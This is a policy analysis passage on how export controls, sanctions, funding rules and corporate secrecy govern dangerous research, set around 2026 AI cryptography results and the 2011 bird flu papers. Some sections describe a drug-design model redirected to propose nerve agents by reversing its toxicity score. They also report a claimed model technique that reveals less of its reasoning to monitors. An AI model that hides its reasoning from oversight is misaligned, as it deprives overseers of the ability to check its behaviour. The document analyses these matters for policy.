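Anthropic's lattice papers show why an author's intention to publish matters. The company showed its results to outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them on 30 November. If it already meant to publish, it could share drafts with foreign reviewers during those two weeks without worrying about export law. If it had decided on the 20th to keep the results secret, a copy given to any foreigner on the 21st would have been unpublished technology. Whether that copy needed a licence would have depended on its contents and where the recipient came from.

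Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have used the exclusion for Fable 5 itself, because the public already had wide access to it. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that using a model releases nothing, since if customers never received the software, Anthropic had not published it. The Review's suggestion works better as a reply to the department. If every answer released the model's technology, Anthropic had been releasing it to a huge public for three days, which looks much like publication. The same reply would not work for Mythos 5, which was available only to a short list of partners.

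Fundamental research has a separate exclusion, which grew out of NSDD-189, the 1985 policy on openness, and uses much the same definition. The researchers must also intend to publish their results and must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Unlike the exclusion for published information, this one protects a laboratory's daily work before there is any manuscript. A professor can discuss half-finished ideas with a Chinese doctoral student without checking whether each conversation needs a licence.

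Researchers can lose the fundamental research exclusion without breaking any rule. A sponsor may check a draft for its own trade secrets or to protect a patent application, but the work no longer qualifies if the researchers let the sponsor veto publication. The same happens if a company decides to keep a finding to itself. The exclusion also does not cover controlled material used in the research. If a company lends a university the secret weights of a controlled model, the findings may be fundamental research, but the weights are still controlled, and a foreign student may need a licence to handle them.

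### Could a letter stop researchers sharing an unpublished result?

An is-informed letter can require a licence only for something the export regulations cover, so the department could not use one to control a paper that is already public. A letter would probably work, though, for a result that a company has chosen to keep secret.

An AI company might find a practical attack on RSA and tell only a team of eight. The military-intelligence regulation would fit this result far better than it fitted Fable 5, because reading other people's messages is much of what military-intelligence services do. If Lutnick sent a letter naming the method, and one of the eight was a Canadian on a work visa in San Francisco, explaining an improvement to her would be an export to Canada. Emailing the file to the London office would be an ordinary export. The department could refuse licences for both. The company's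 American employees in San Francisco could still discuss the attack with each other and work on it, because export law restricts the transfer of knowledge to foreigners and gives the department no power to stop the research.

It is harder to say whether the company could respond by publishing the method. Until the company posts the paper, the method is unpublished technology, and putting it online sends it abroad. But for many years the regulations included sample questions with official answers, and one concerned a scientist who wanted to send a paper on a controlled subject to a foreign journal. The official answer was that she needed no licence, because the rules did not cover technology that the transaction itself would make public. On that reading, the company could publish despite the letter. The department might argue that a letter about a specific danger overrides this general advice,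 but it would then be requiring a licence to publish mathematics, the kind of requirement that judges criticised in Bernstein's case.

Under these rules, a company that agreed to the NSA's reported request to OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government a legal power that it might not otherwise have had. By confining its codebreaking research to a small team working with the agency, the company would be accepting a restriction for national security reasons. Its work would probably no longer count as fundamental research, and the Commerce Department could then send a letter requiring a license for its unpublished results. If the company instead refused and published each result as soon as it was ready, the department would have nothing to license. The companies may well have considered the added government power acceptable, since publishing a working attack immediately would be reckless.

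### Informational materials in sanctions law

Sanctions are separate from export controls. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can forbid Americans to deal with a hostile country or its citizens, and the Treasury Department enforces the ban. The Act covers many services and transactions that export rules do not, which could help the government cut off foreign users of an AI model. However, the Berman Amendment of 1988 denies the president power under the Act to restrict, even indirectly, trade in "informational materials" such as books, films and photographs. Congress later extended this exemption to every format and medium.

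The protection is broad for finished work. In 2020 two federal trial judges temporarily blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok, partly because the restrictions would have limited the exchange of informational materials. An American mathematician can sell her published textbook to a reader in Iran.

The Treasury has read the amendment more narrowly for work that does not yet exist. In 2003 it told the IEEE, an engineering society, that editing papers by Iranian authors was a service requiring a licence. It reversed its position on peer review and editing the next year and, after publishers and authors sued, issued a general permission for most ordinary publishing. Officials can therefore interfere with a journal without objecting to anything in its articles, by regulating editing as a service.

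Legion argued in its lawsuit that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials, which the Berman Amendment exempts from the emergency powers law. The Treasury's older reading of the amendment would be an obstacle, because it excludes materials that don't yet exist at the time of the transaction, and a model writes its answer only after the customer asks. But Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no equivalent to the amendment. Export regulations have a similar exclusion for published information, but the department can amend it without Congress.

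### The voluntary framework and the threat of more controls

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which promised that the government would not impose restrictions of this kind. The order set up a voluntary framework for developers to give officials early access to their most advanced models, and stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security noted in a separate analysis that the order cited no statute supporting compulsory licensing, and predicted that courts would quickly stop an attempt to impose it.

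The Commerce Department avoided that obstacle by relying on export law, which the order did not mention as a basis for licensing. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the White House's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said he had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a general release around 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events and the unpublished framework together amount to de facto licensing.

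The Center, a liberal research group that opposes Trump on most things, concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another president might have taken it. It objects that there are no published standards and no way to appeal. Several senators have written to the administration asking for information about the framework. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders also did not know whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

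"Licensing" is too strong a word in one respect. An unlicensed exporter commits an offence, whereas a developer that releases a model without asking the government breaks no known law. But a developer that depends on foreign customers and staff, and has seen the government shut down a rival's best product in one evening, has little reason to release without asking. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block dangerous releases, but argues that this power should come from a statute with a fair and transparent process, and that the June order had neither.

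Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the new White House task force on AI, where he manages relations with the developers. In October he made the threat explicit when he agreed, in an interview with The Information, that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He said Anthropic had come under controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw its model (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He cited the old limits on exporting encryption as a precedent, but the government gave up most of those limits in 2000, while constitutional challenges to them were still unresolved.

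Michael was talking about companies and their products, and nobody has reported that he threatened to restrict a paper. The threat could still affect research, because officials cannot retrieve a paper once a company has posted it, but they can impose controls on the company's next model. The NSA reportedly made its request that autumn to OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had models to sell.

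## The bird flu papers and the review of dangerous biology, 2011 to 2026

In 2011 two research teams reported that they had altered bird flu viruses so that they spread through the air between ferrets. A US government advisory board asked the teams to publish without the details, then changed its mind three months later, and both papers came out in 2012. American officials have since concentrated on deciding which biology experiments receive public money, long before there is a paper to publish. Control over funding gives them power over university scientists, but the companies that build the most advanced AI models pay for their own research.

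### The two studies and the request to cut them

The H5N1 virus lives mainly in birds. By 2011 it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it very rarely spread between people, and scientists did not know whether it could evolve to do so easily. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin studied the question in ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do. Both teams produced viruses that could spread between mammals. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, said it had paid for both studies.

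The government showed the manuscripts to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of scientists and security specialists that can only advise. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals print the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let a hostile reader repeat the work. In Bostrom's terms, it wanted to hold back a data hazard but release the idea, because it thought health officials needed to know that H5N1 could cause a pandemic.

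Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The editors of both journals agreed to wait, but *Science* would cooperate only if the government planned a way to give the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and more than 30 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, which lasted about a year. The pause was public from the start, unlike the one the NSA reportedly requested in 2026, and the scientists said they wanted to give governments and other experts time to discuss the work.

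### Why redaction failed

Someone had to keep the deleted passages and decide who could read them. A laboratory in Vietnam that checks poultry for dangerous strains would have had a good claim to see them, and so would a vaccine company. An official would have needed to verify each applicant, obtain a promise of secrecy and have some remedy if the applicant broke it. No lawful system for this was ready. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) called for a secure way to share such details with people who had a legitimate need for them, and acknowledged that many of the obstacles were legal.

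Neither classification nor export controls suited the case. Classification would have shut out foreign health officials without clearances, and a team in Rotterdam already had half of the secret information. Export controls exclude published information, but that exclusion would no longer have covered the deleted details, so emailing them to the laboratory in Vietnam might have required an American export licence.

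Some of the information was also already public, because Fouchier had announced his results at a scientific meeting in Malta in September 2011, before the board saw the manuscript. The board noted that both teams had used well-known techniques, so a skilled laboratory that knew the experiment had worked could perhaps have repeated it without the deleted passages. Redaction would still have hindered people who could follow instructions but could not work out the method themselves, the group that Shevlane and Dafoe think publication helps most. That benefit would have shrunk with each additional person who received the full text.

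In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought Fouchier, Kawaoka and other experts together in Geneva. The two researchers presented unpublished data and clarified their findings, and most participants favored publishing both papers in full after a delay. Fouchier and Kawaoka then revised their manuscripts.

### The votes of March 2012

The board met again on 29 and 30 March, in closed session. Its members read the new versions, questioned the authors and received a classified briefing. They applied the principle that scientists should be free to communicate a result unless someone could directly misuse it to create a significant, near-term danger, or the danger is so great that no benefit could justify it. On that basis they voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, after some scientific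 clarifications and without any additional information that would help someone make a virus both highly lethal and airborne.

The 18 members were specialists who had read the manuscript and could question its author, yet they disagreed about what Fouchier's viruses could do. The majority concluded that none of them appeared to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought that some of them did spread this way and seemed as dangerous as the original strain. A single official would have had to choose one interpretation, perhaps without realising that there was another.

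They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority thought that knowing which genetic changes mattered could help health agencies assess new strains and choose vaccines to stockpile. The minority thought monitoring was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. They also argued that the virus might evolve differently in nature than in the laboratory, so the findings could even distract people from more important changes.

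The majority also feared that other countries would see the United States as keeping useful health information to itself. Flu research relies on samples that countries where the virus circulates send abroad. WHO had warned on 30 December that the new research could undermine the 2011 agreement on sharing these samples, according to the National Academies' *Official Statements*.

It is hard to tell how much the votes changed because of the revised science and how much because redaction had failed. In December the board could recommend redaction as a compromise. By March there was no way to share the redacted details, so members in effect had to choose between publishing Fouchier's findings and suppressing them. Some who would have preferred the compromise may have voted to publish. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June.

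### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also needed permission from his own government. Dutch officials were surprised by the American debate and convinced that an export licence was the only instrument they had, according to slides published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2021). They relied on a 2009 European regulation, since replaced, that aimed to prevent the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The European Society for Virology explained in a letter (ESV, 2015) that officials treated publication in *Science*, an American journal, as an export. It remained unclear whether they would have objected to a journal inside the European Union, which people everywhere could also have read.

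This was apparently the first time a European government had required a scientist to get an export licence before submitting a manuscript to an international journal. Fouchier at first refused to apply, as CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012) reported on 17 April. He risked up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He then applied under protest and had the licence by the end of April.

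ESV blames the licence for the seven-week gap between the two publications. That is probably only part of the explanation, since the American board had also asked Fouchier for clarifications. American export rules let Kawaoka send his manuscript from Wisconsin to *Nature* in London without a licence.

Erasmus went to court to establish that scientists do not need export licences to publish. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government, so similar Dutch studies would also need a permit, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. In mid-2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that decision. It held that the lower court should not have taken the case, because Erasmus had asked for a licence and received one.

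The annulment left the main question open, much as the American encryption lawsuits had. To get a ruling, Fouchier would probably have had to be refused a licence, or publish without one and risk prison. Most scientists in his position would take the licence, so a government can keep a doubtful rule for years by approving every application.

### Control through public money

A government has no duty to pay for an experiment. If a university breaks the conditions of a grant, the government can withdraw the money without prosecuting anyone or seeking an injunction. Scientists can also turn a grant down, so courts accept many grant conditions that they would strike down as general laws.

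Courts have limited the conditions the government can attach to funding. In 2013, in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society*, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require American health charities to adopt a policy opposing prostitution in return for money to fight AIDS. The government may define the project it pays for, but it may not use the grant to control what the recipient says elsewhere. Courts may also reject controls on what scientists publish about the funded project itself. In 1991 a federal trial judge ruled for Stanford University, which had refused a clause letting an NIH official block publication of preliminary findings about an artificial heart. Government decisions about which experiments to fund are therefore more likely to survive a legal challenge than restrictions on what scientists may write about them.

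The government issued the first policy of this kind for dangerous biology on 29 March 2012, the day the board reconvened. The policy required agencies to check the research they funded for seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed germs and toxins. A 2014 policy made universities responsible for part of this review. That October the government also stopped new funding for experiments that might make flu and two other respiratory viruses more dangerous. It lifted the halt in December 2017, after writing guidance for reviewing such proposals one at a time.

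In May 2024 the Biden administration merged these arrangements into a single policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Universities had spent months preparing for it when, on 5 May, Donald Trump signed the order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), in which he accused Biden of allowing dangerous research with too little oversight. "Gain-of-function" research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The order concerned the kinds that could make a germ more harmful, and Trump gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

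NIH stopped accepting new proposals for such work two days later. In June it ended or suspended support for existing projects, including unfunded collaborations, as the University of Maine told its researchers. The replacement policy arrived more than ten months late, on 20 July 2026.

### The policy of July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal money for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. One of these outcomes is a germ that spreads more easily. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson welcomes the ban and reads it as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

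The policy's definition of serious harm includes "an information hazard". On a plain reading, an agency could refuse to fund an experiment, even in a perfectly secure laboratory, because other people might misuse the results. The policy doesn't define "information hazard". If officials used Bostrom's definition, the term would cover a great deal of ordinary medicine, so the policy's reach depends heavily on how strictly they apply the requirement of substantial harm.

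A scientist who applies for money must state in writing whether the project could produce one of the seven outcomes. If it might, a committee at the university assesses the risks and benefits, and a new independent body recommends whether to fund it, normally within 90 days. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the applications from scientists who declared no such risk. A university or scientist who breaks the rules can lose current grants and up to five years of future ones.

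ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, wrote in a summary with the same title that the government does not intend to impede publication. But under the policy, a safety plan can include warning journals before submission and managing what information the team shares. A scientist who accepts the grant also accepts that plan, which is in some tension with the 1985 directive against restricting reports of unclassified fundamental research. The policy gives journals no new duties and only suggests that they consider stricter review.

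The earlier policies relied on lists, so a researcher could start by checking whether a germ was on one. The new policy requires a judgement about consequences, which can catch an unlisted germ but makes it harder to know what the rules forbid. Even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the wording will confuse people, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (September 2026) proposes objective criteria.

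NIH announced in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects it had already flagged would stay paused until the new system was running. The deadlines were 18 October for the independent review body and 17 November for guidance to universities. By early December there was no clear sign that the government had met either deadline.

### Whom the rules leave out

A biotechnology company that uses only its own money can still do an experiment that the government refuses to fund. In a footnote to the policy, officials concede that stopping all such research would require a new law. The policy "strongly" encourages companies and institutes without federal money to adopt similar checks, and those that do not may lose eligibility for future grants and contracts. A company that wants neither can ignore that risk. But a university that takes federal money for one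 project must also report risky work that private donors fund.

The main exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which restricts who may possess, use or transfer certain dangerous germs and toxins, whoever pays for the research. It does not restrict papers about them.

The policy also permits purely computational research, including AI models that design new organisms, unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. If someone then proposes to make the organism with federal money, the ordinary rules apply. The White House is to convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this approach with a ban.

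### Comparing biology with AI

Public money gives the government much less influence over AI than over biology. Federal grants support much university research on machine learning, but private companies pay for nearly all the training of the most advanced models. Conditions on grants would therefore mainly restrict academics, who publish most of what they find, and would not affect the companies with the strongest models. The nearest substitute, the government's power as a customer, is weak. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 less than four months after Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology.

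Biology also has barriers to misuse that remain after publication. Someone who reads Fouchier's paper still needs a suitable virus, a laboratory and people with the skill to do the work safely. The Select Agent Program limits access to the virus, and DNA synthesis companies can screen orders. A new AI training method faces a similar barrier because it needs advanced chips, but a practical attack on RSA that ran on ordinary computers would face almost none. If a board wrongly approved a dangerous biology paper, officials could still stop some of the people who tried to use it. If it wrongly approved a paper describing the RSA attack, they could only hurry everyone onto new encryption.

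AI has no official equivalent of the board that voted on the bird flu papers. CAISI tests models, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group advises people who ask, but neither has a public mandate to judge whether a manuscript is too dangerous to publish. Journals also mattered in 2011 because two editors could hold both papers for months, whereas AI researchers often post their work online without waiting for an editor.

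Even in biology, the board has weakened. According to NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, it can have 25 voting members, but the page listed only five in September 2026 and no meeting after November 2024. Its estimated annual cost was about $147,000, excluding staff. It is currently assigned to recommend ways to reduce the dangers of AI models in biology, including information hazards from published computational research. That assignment is based on the 2024 policy, which the government has replaced.

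### Reviewing a project before it starts

In 2012 the board urged officials to identify dangers early in a project rather than when a manuscript is ready, and American policy has followed that advice. This approach works best when reviewers can recognize the danger from the proposal, before there are results, as with a plan to make a virus more transmissible.

A serious objection to copying this system is that AI results are harder to foresee. Under the 2026 policy, reviewers should consider outcomes that experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood" and disregard those that are possible but highly unlikely. Few experts reviewing a plan to train a general reasoning model would have predicted that one would disprove the exponential time hypothesis, let alone that the disproof would help people attack encryption. A reviewer also might not worry about a model for designing medicines,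 although one such model generated toxic molecules when its developers asked for them.

The objection is weaker for projects with a stated target. If a company tells its best model to look for weaknesses in ML-KEM, reviewers know what success would mean, even if they cannot predict whether the model will succeed. They could examine such projects in advance without examining all AI research, but grant conditions would not give them the authority they would need over private companies.

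Under the 2026 policy, a scientist whose experiment unexpectedly seems to meet the definition of banned research must stop at once and notify the university and the funding agency within 24 hours. AI developers could adopt this rule more easily than advance review, because it doesn't require them to predict results. But a researcher would have to recognise the danger, which may be difficult when the result is pure mathematics. Stopping would also achieve less than it does in virology, where the virus can be locked in a freezer, because a mathematician who has read a model's proof already knows how the attack works.

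## AI developers withholding their own results, 2018 to 2026

A company that pays for its own AI research can keep the results secret without anyone's permission, and outsiders cannot appeal the decision. AI developers began openly withholding results in 2018, at first mostly citing safety. By 2025 Google DeepMind, one of the largest developers, was reportedly withholding results to protect a commercial lead.

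### The first warnings and MIRI's policy

In February 2018 Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals and governments might use AI for hacking, fraud and propaganda. The co-authors included Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and Allan Dafoe. The report suggested that the field consider assessing the risks of some research before publication and sharing some results only with selected groups, but it did not say which results to withhold.

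OpenAI, still a nonprofit, wrote in its charter that it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", as Axios reported in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian nonprofit that studied how to make advanced AI safe, went further in November 2018. Soares (2018) announced in *2018 update our new research directions* that most of MIRI's results would stay internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them. Staff would usually release results only if they expected a specific safety benefit.

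Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, argued that nobody can reliably tell in advance which ideas about safety will also help people build more powerful systems. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with an upper and a lower bound, so if a length is between 3.1 and 3.2 metres, twice the length is between 6.2 and 6.4. It guards against errors but doesn't make computers faster, so publishing an idea like that would be safe. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a picture of a cat, but it was central to the discovery of systems that can. If MIRI's ideas were like probability theory, their uses might take years to appear, and Soares thought this could justify delaying publication for a very long time.

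Some of Soares's reasons for withholding MIRI's results had little to do with danger. Writing for outsiders took time, and MIRI's researchers reported that they thought more freely in closed meetings, where they did not have to worry about what an idea might lead to. Soares expected that withholding results would make it harder to recruit, raise money and get criticism from outsiders.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that MIRI's secrecy policy would at least produce evidence about the consequences of secrecy. It has produced very little, because outsiders don't know what MIRI found and so cannot judge whether it withheld anything dangerous. *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* describes the organization's later move towards policy work and public outreach.

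### GPT-2 in four stages

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, which was unusual at the time. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails or flood social media with abuse, so it released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. It released a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

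*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that releasing the model in stages over nine months gave OpenAI time to learn from the smaller versions before it released the larger ones. In May the company also published samples of text from all four versions to help others build tools that detect machine-written text. It gave four research institutions early access to study misuse, detection and bias.

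OpenAI also monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. It found people discussing misuse of the model, but only a few explicit plans and no clear sharing of malicious code. These people seemed to understand little about machine learning, and their discussions had faded by mid-May. OpenAI attributed the discussions to press coverage of its own announcement, which would make its warning a small attention hazard in Bostrom's terms.

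Monitoring public forums gives good evidence about amateurs but little about governments or skilled criminals, who do not make their plans there. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge this and add that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

Meanwhile, students were copying the model. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show how easily an attacker could do the same. This was a small example of the unilateralist's curse, because Leahy's decision not to publish could not keep the model private once the Brown students had released their version. By November, OpenAI had accepted that motivated people could reproduce its results whatever it decided.

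One of the Brown students, Aaron Gokaslan, compared OpenAI's wait of several months with the delay of about one month that is common for software flaws. The two cases differ because software researchers are waiting for a repair. No repair for GPT-2 was due at the end of the nine months, and people could only become more suspicious of what they read.

Staged release also requires the developer to keep control of the weights. In 2022 Stability AI first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

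### The drug-design model that proposed nerve agents

In 2021 a company that used AI to find new medicines was due to speak at a conference on arms control. Speakers there often consider beforehand how someone might misuse their work, according to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*. Fabio Urbina and colleagues at the company decided to test whether their software could design poisons.

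The software proposed molecules, scored them and searched for ones with higher scores. Predicted toxicity normally lowered a molecule's score, but the team reversed this so that toxicity raised it. In less than six hours, the software produced tens of thousands of candidates, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic.

The team published its account in 2022 as a warning and left out the operational details. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that nobody made or tested any of the new molecules. The study therefore showed how easily someone could redirect such a model, but not that the new molecules were deadly.

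Withholding the details probably gave limited protection, because the central idea, reversing a score, can be stated in one sentence. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* observes that anyone with a computer and basic knowledge of coding can now use machine learning in chemistry. Making the chemicals is much harder. Kosal, an expert quoted in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, explains that someone would still need materials and considerable skill to produce a toxic compound and handle it safely, especially if nobody had ever studied it. A state weapons programme might have the materials and skill, but its chemists could probably have thought of reversing the score themselves.

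### Weighing what attackers and defenders gain

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their 2020 paper in response to the argument over GPT-2. They thought both sides had borrowed too readily from computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps get it fixed. They proposed a framework for assessing how publication would change what attackers and defenders can do.

The analysis first covers what attackers would have learned anyway (counterfactual possession), and then whether they could use the result. Some attackers do not read research, and others would need money, equipment or further knowledge that the paper does not supply. Who benefits also depends on what the researchers release. The basic insight helps skilled groups that could almost have found it themselves, code helps less skilled groups, and model weights help people who cannot afford to train a model.

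A tool intended for defence may also help attackers. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, partly to help detect such articles. When they removed the articles that their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to spot. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter articles in the same way.

The same analysis applies to defenders. A published warning adds nothing if they already know about the danger, as they probably do when a technology has one obvious misuse. If they don't know, the warning's value depends on how many more people will work on a defence and whether an effective one is possible. Defenders then have to deploy that defence, which is far easier with software than with door locks.

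Shevlane and Dafoe think AI often does badly on these last points because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals successfully imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone because people trust a familiar voice, and no software update can change that. Software might detect fake voices, but using it widely could mean monitoring everyone's calls and raising false alarms about genuine ones. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, but they support this with examples and do not measure how often it happens.

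### A training method and a software flaw

Suppose a laboratory finds a way to halve the cost of training powerful models, and a security firm finds a flaw in software that runs many websites. The figures below are invented. Exposure is the number of hostile groups that have the result, multiplied by the share of their targets still vulnerable.

| | Software flaw | Training method |
|---|---|---|
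| Hostile groups able to use it | 100 | 10 |
| Groups that would find it anyway | 30 | 2 |
| Targets still vulnerable after publication | 5% | 90% |
| Exposure if the finder tells nobody | 30 | 2 |
| Exposure after publication | 5 | 9 |

If the firm tells nobody about the flaw, the 30 groups that find it themselves can attack every website. If it warns the software's makers and publishes once most users have installed a fix, all 100 groups learn of the flaw but can attack only one site in 20.

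No patch exists to protect against misuse of the training method. Publishing it gives eight more hostile groups a cheaper way to build a powerful model, while their targets can do little to defend themselves with the same knowledge. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar point about nuclear research, observing that the blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

These verdicts can change. If the flaw is in hardware and only 20% of owners replace it, exposure after publication rises to 80, and secrecy looks better. If all ten groups would soon find the training method themselves, withholding it achieves almost nothing. AI may make such independent discovery more common. Scientific American describes two groups that reached overlapping results in cryptography with help from the same AI.

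Even a flaw that owners can repair is dangerous for a while. The Free Press Journal reports that after PHP's developers issued emergency patches in October 2026, attempts to exploit the flaws surged and some organisations took their websites offline. The table also leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as cheaper models for hospitals and universities.

### What the leading laboratories publish now

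In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper interviewed seven current and former staff, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind now reportedly held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and required researchers to get several approvals.

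Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes an interviewee who could not imagine the company releasing "the transformer papers" today. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern chatbots, in 2017, and OpenAI built GPT-2 on it. Berkowitz's *Shifting tides* reports DeepMind's reply that the new process helps scientists learn early what they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. The details of the embargo all come from one newspaper's interviews, although DeepMind did not dispute in its reply that its process had changed.

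OpenAI publishes some striking results from its models while keeping the models' designs secret. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced progress on long-standing problems in fields including lattice cryptography. The company released computer-checkable proofs and a paper explaining them, but not the prompts, as Willison (2026) noted on 1 August. Four months later, Mark Chen's memo on cryptography reportedly listed lattices among the subjects staff should not put to the models.

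Anthropic also guards its model designs. In the autumn of 2026 it agreed to give staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, "employee-like access" to its offices and tools. Anthropic's employees may share information with them, except in categories such as the architecture, or internal design, of its models. Anthropic considers these categories especially likely to leak, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

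*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, found that companies tended to publish tests of their models' capabilities and risks. They revealed least about training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release.

### Safety motives and commercial ones

The motive for secrecy is easiest to identify when a result is dangerous or commercially valuable, but not both. MIRI had no product to protect, so safety is a believable reason for its policy, along with the convenience that Soares openly described. DeepMind researchers said the company had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A poor test score is little help to an attacker, so the motive was probably commercial.

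The same researchers said that DeepMind held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, but the motive there is harder to interpret. A company might reasonably keep such a finding quiet while its rival fixes the flaw, or it might want to avoid a public quarrel. The six-month embargo looks more commercial, because a fixed delay gives a company a useful head start in a fast-moving business but does not make a dangerous method safe.

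Outsiders often cannot tell which motive led a developer to withhold a new model design. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people check for signs of bad behaviour. On 1 September 2026 the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused". He also said publicly that he worried about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor.

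If such a technique exists, OpenAI has a safety reason to hide it, because rivals who copied it would also have models that are harder to oversee. It has a commercial reason too, because those rivals would have stronger products. Either reason would lead OpenAI to withhold the technique, so no one can tell from a company statement which one mattered more.

The dispute that followed is also hard to settle from outside. OpenAI investigated the leak and fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company told The Wall Street Journal that the three had violated its policies on sensitive information. They deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and say they had warned colleagues about designs that would make models harder to understand and had pushed for more cooperation with other companies on safety.

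A company that says it withheld a result for safety could make that motive more believable by showing the result to independent experts who promise secrecy, and by stating what would have to change before it published the result. It would also have to publish results that are harmless but embarrassing.

### Research that outsiders cannot check

Secrecy makes it harder to find mistakes in a developer's claims. OpenAI published a paper of nearly 250 pages on problems that its Astra model had addressed, and because outside experts had the full paper, they were able to find an important fault within days. Scientific American reports that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas from other mathematicians without properly citing them. This contradicted OpenAI's claim that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade.

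AI developers' safety claims rarely get independent scrutiny. OpenAI let researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, assess its safety systems in a trial arrangement, but METR said the company redacted some of METR's findings. Korbak says that OpenAI staff are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He is in a dispute with the company, so his account needs corroboration from current employees.

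Outside testers also depend on the developer for access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that people might think auditors would lose early access if they reported something unflattering. It proposes that a neutral board choose who gets access during a staged release. Such a board could give access to critics whom a company would not invite, but it could not make the company share a method it wanted to keep secret.

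### Knowledge in fewer hands

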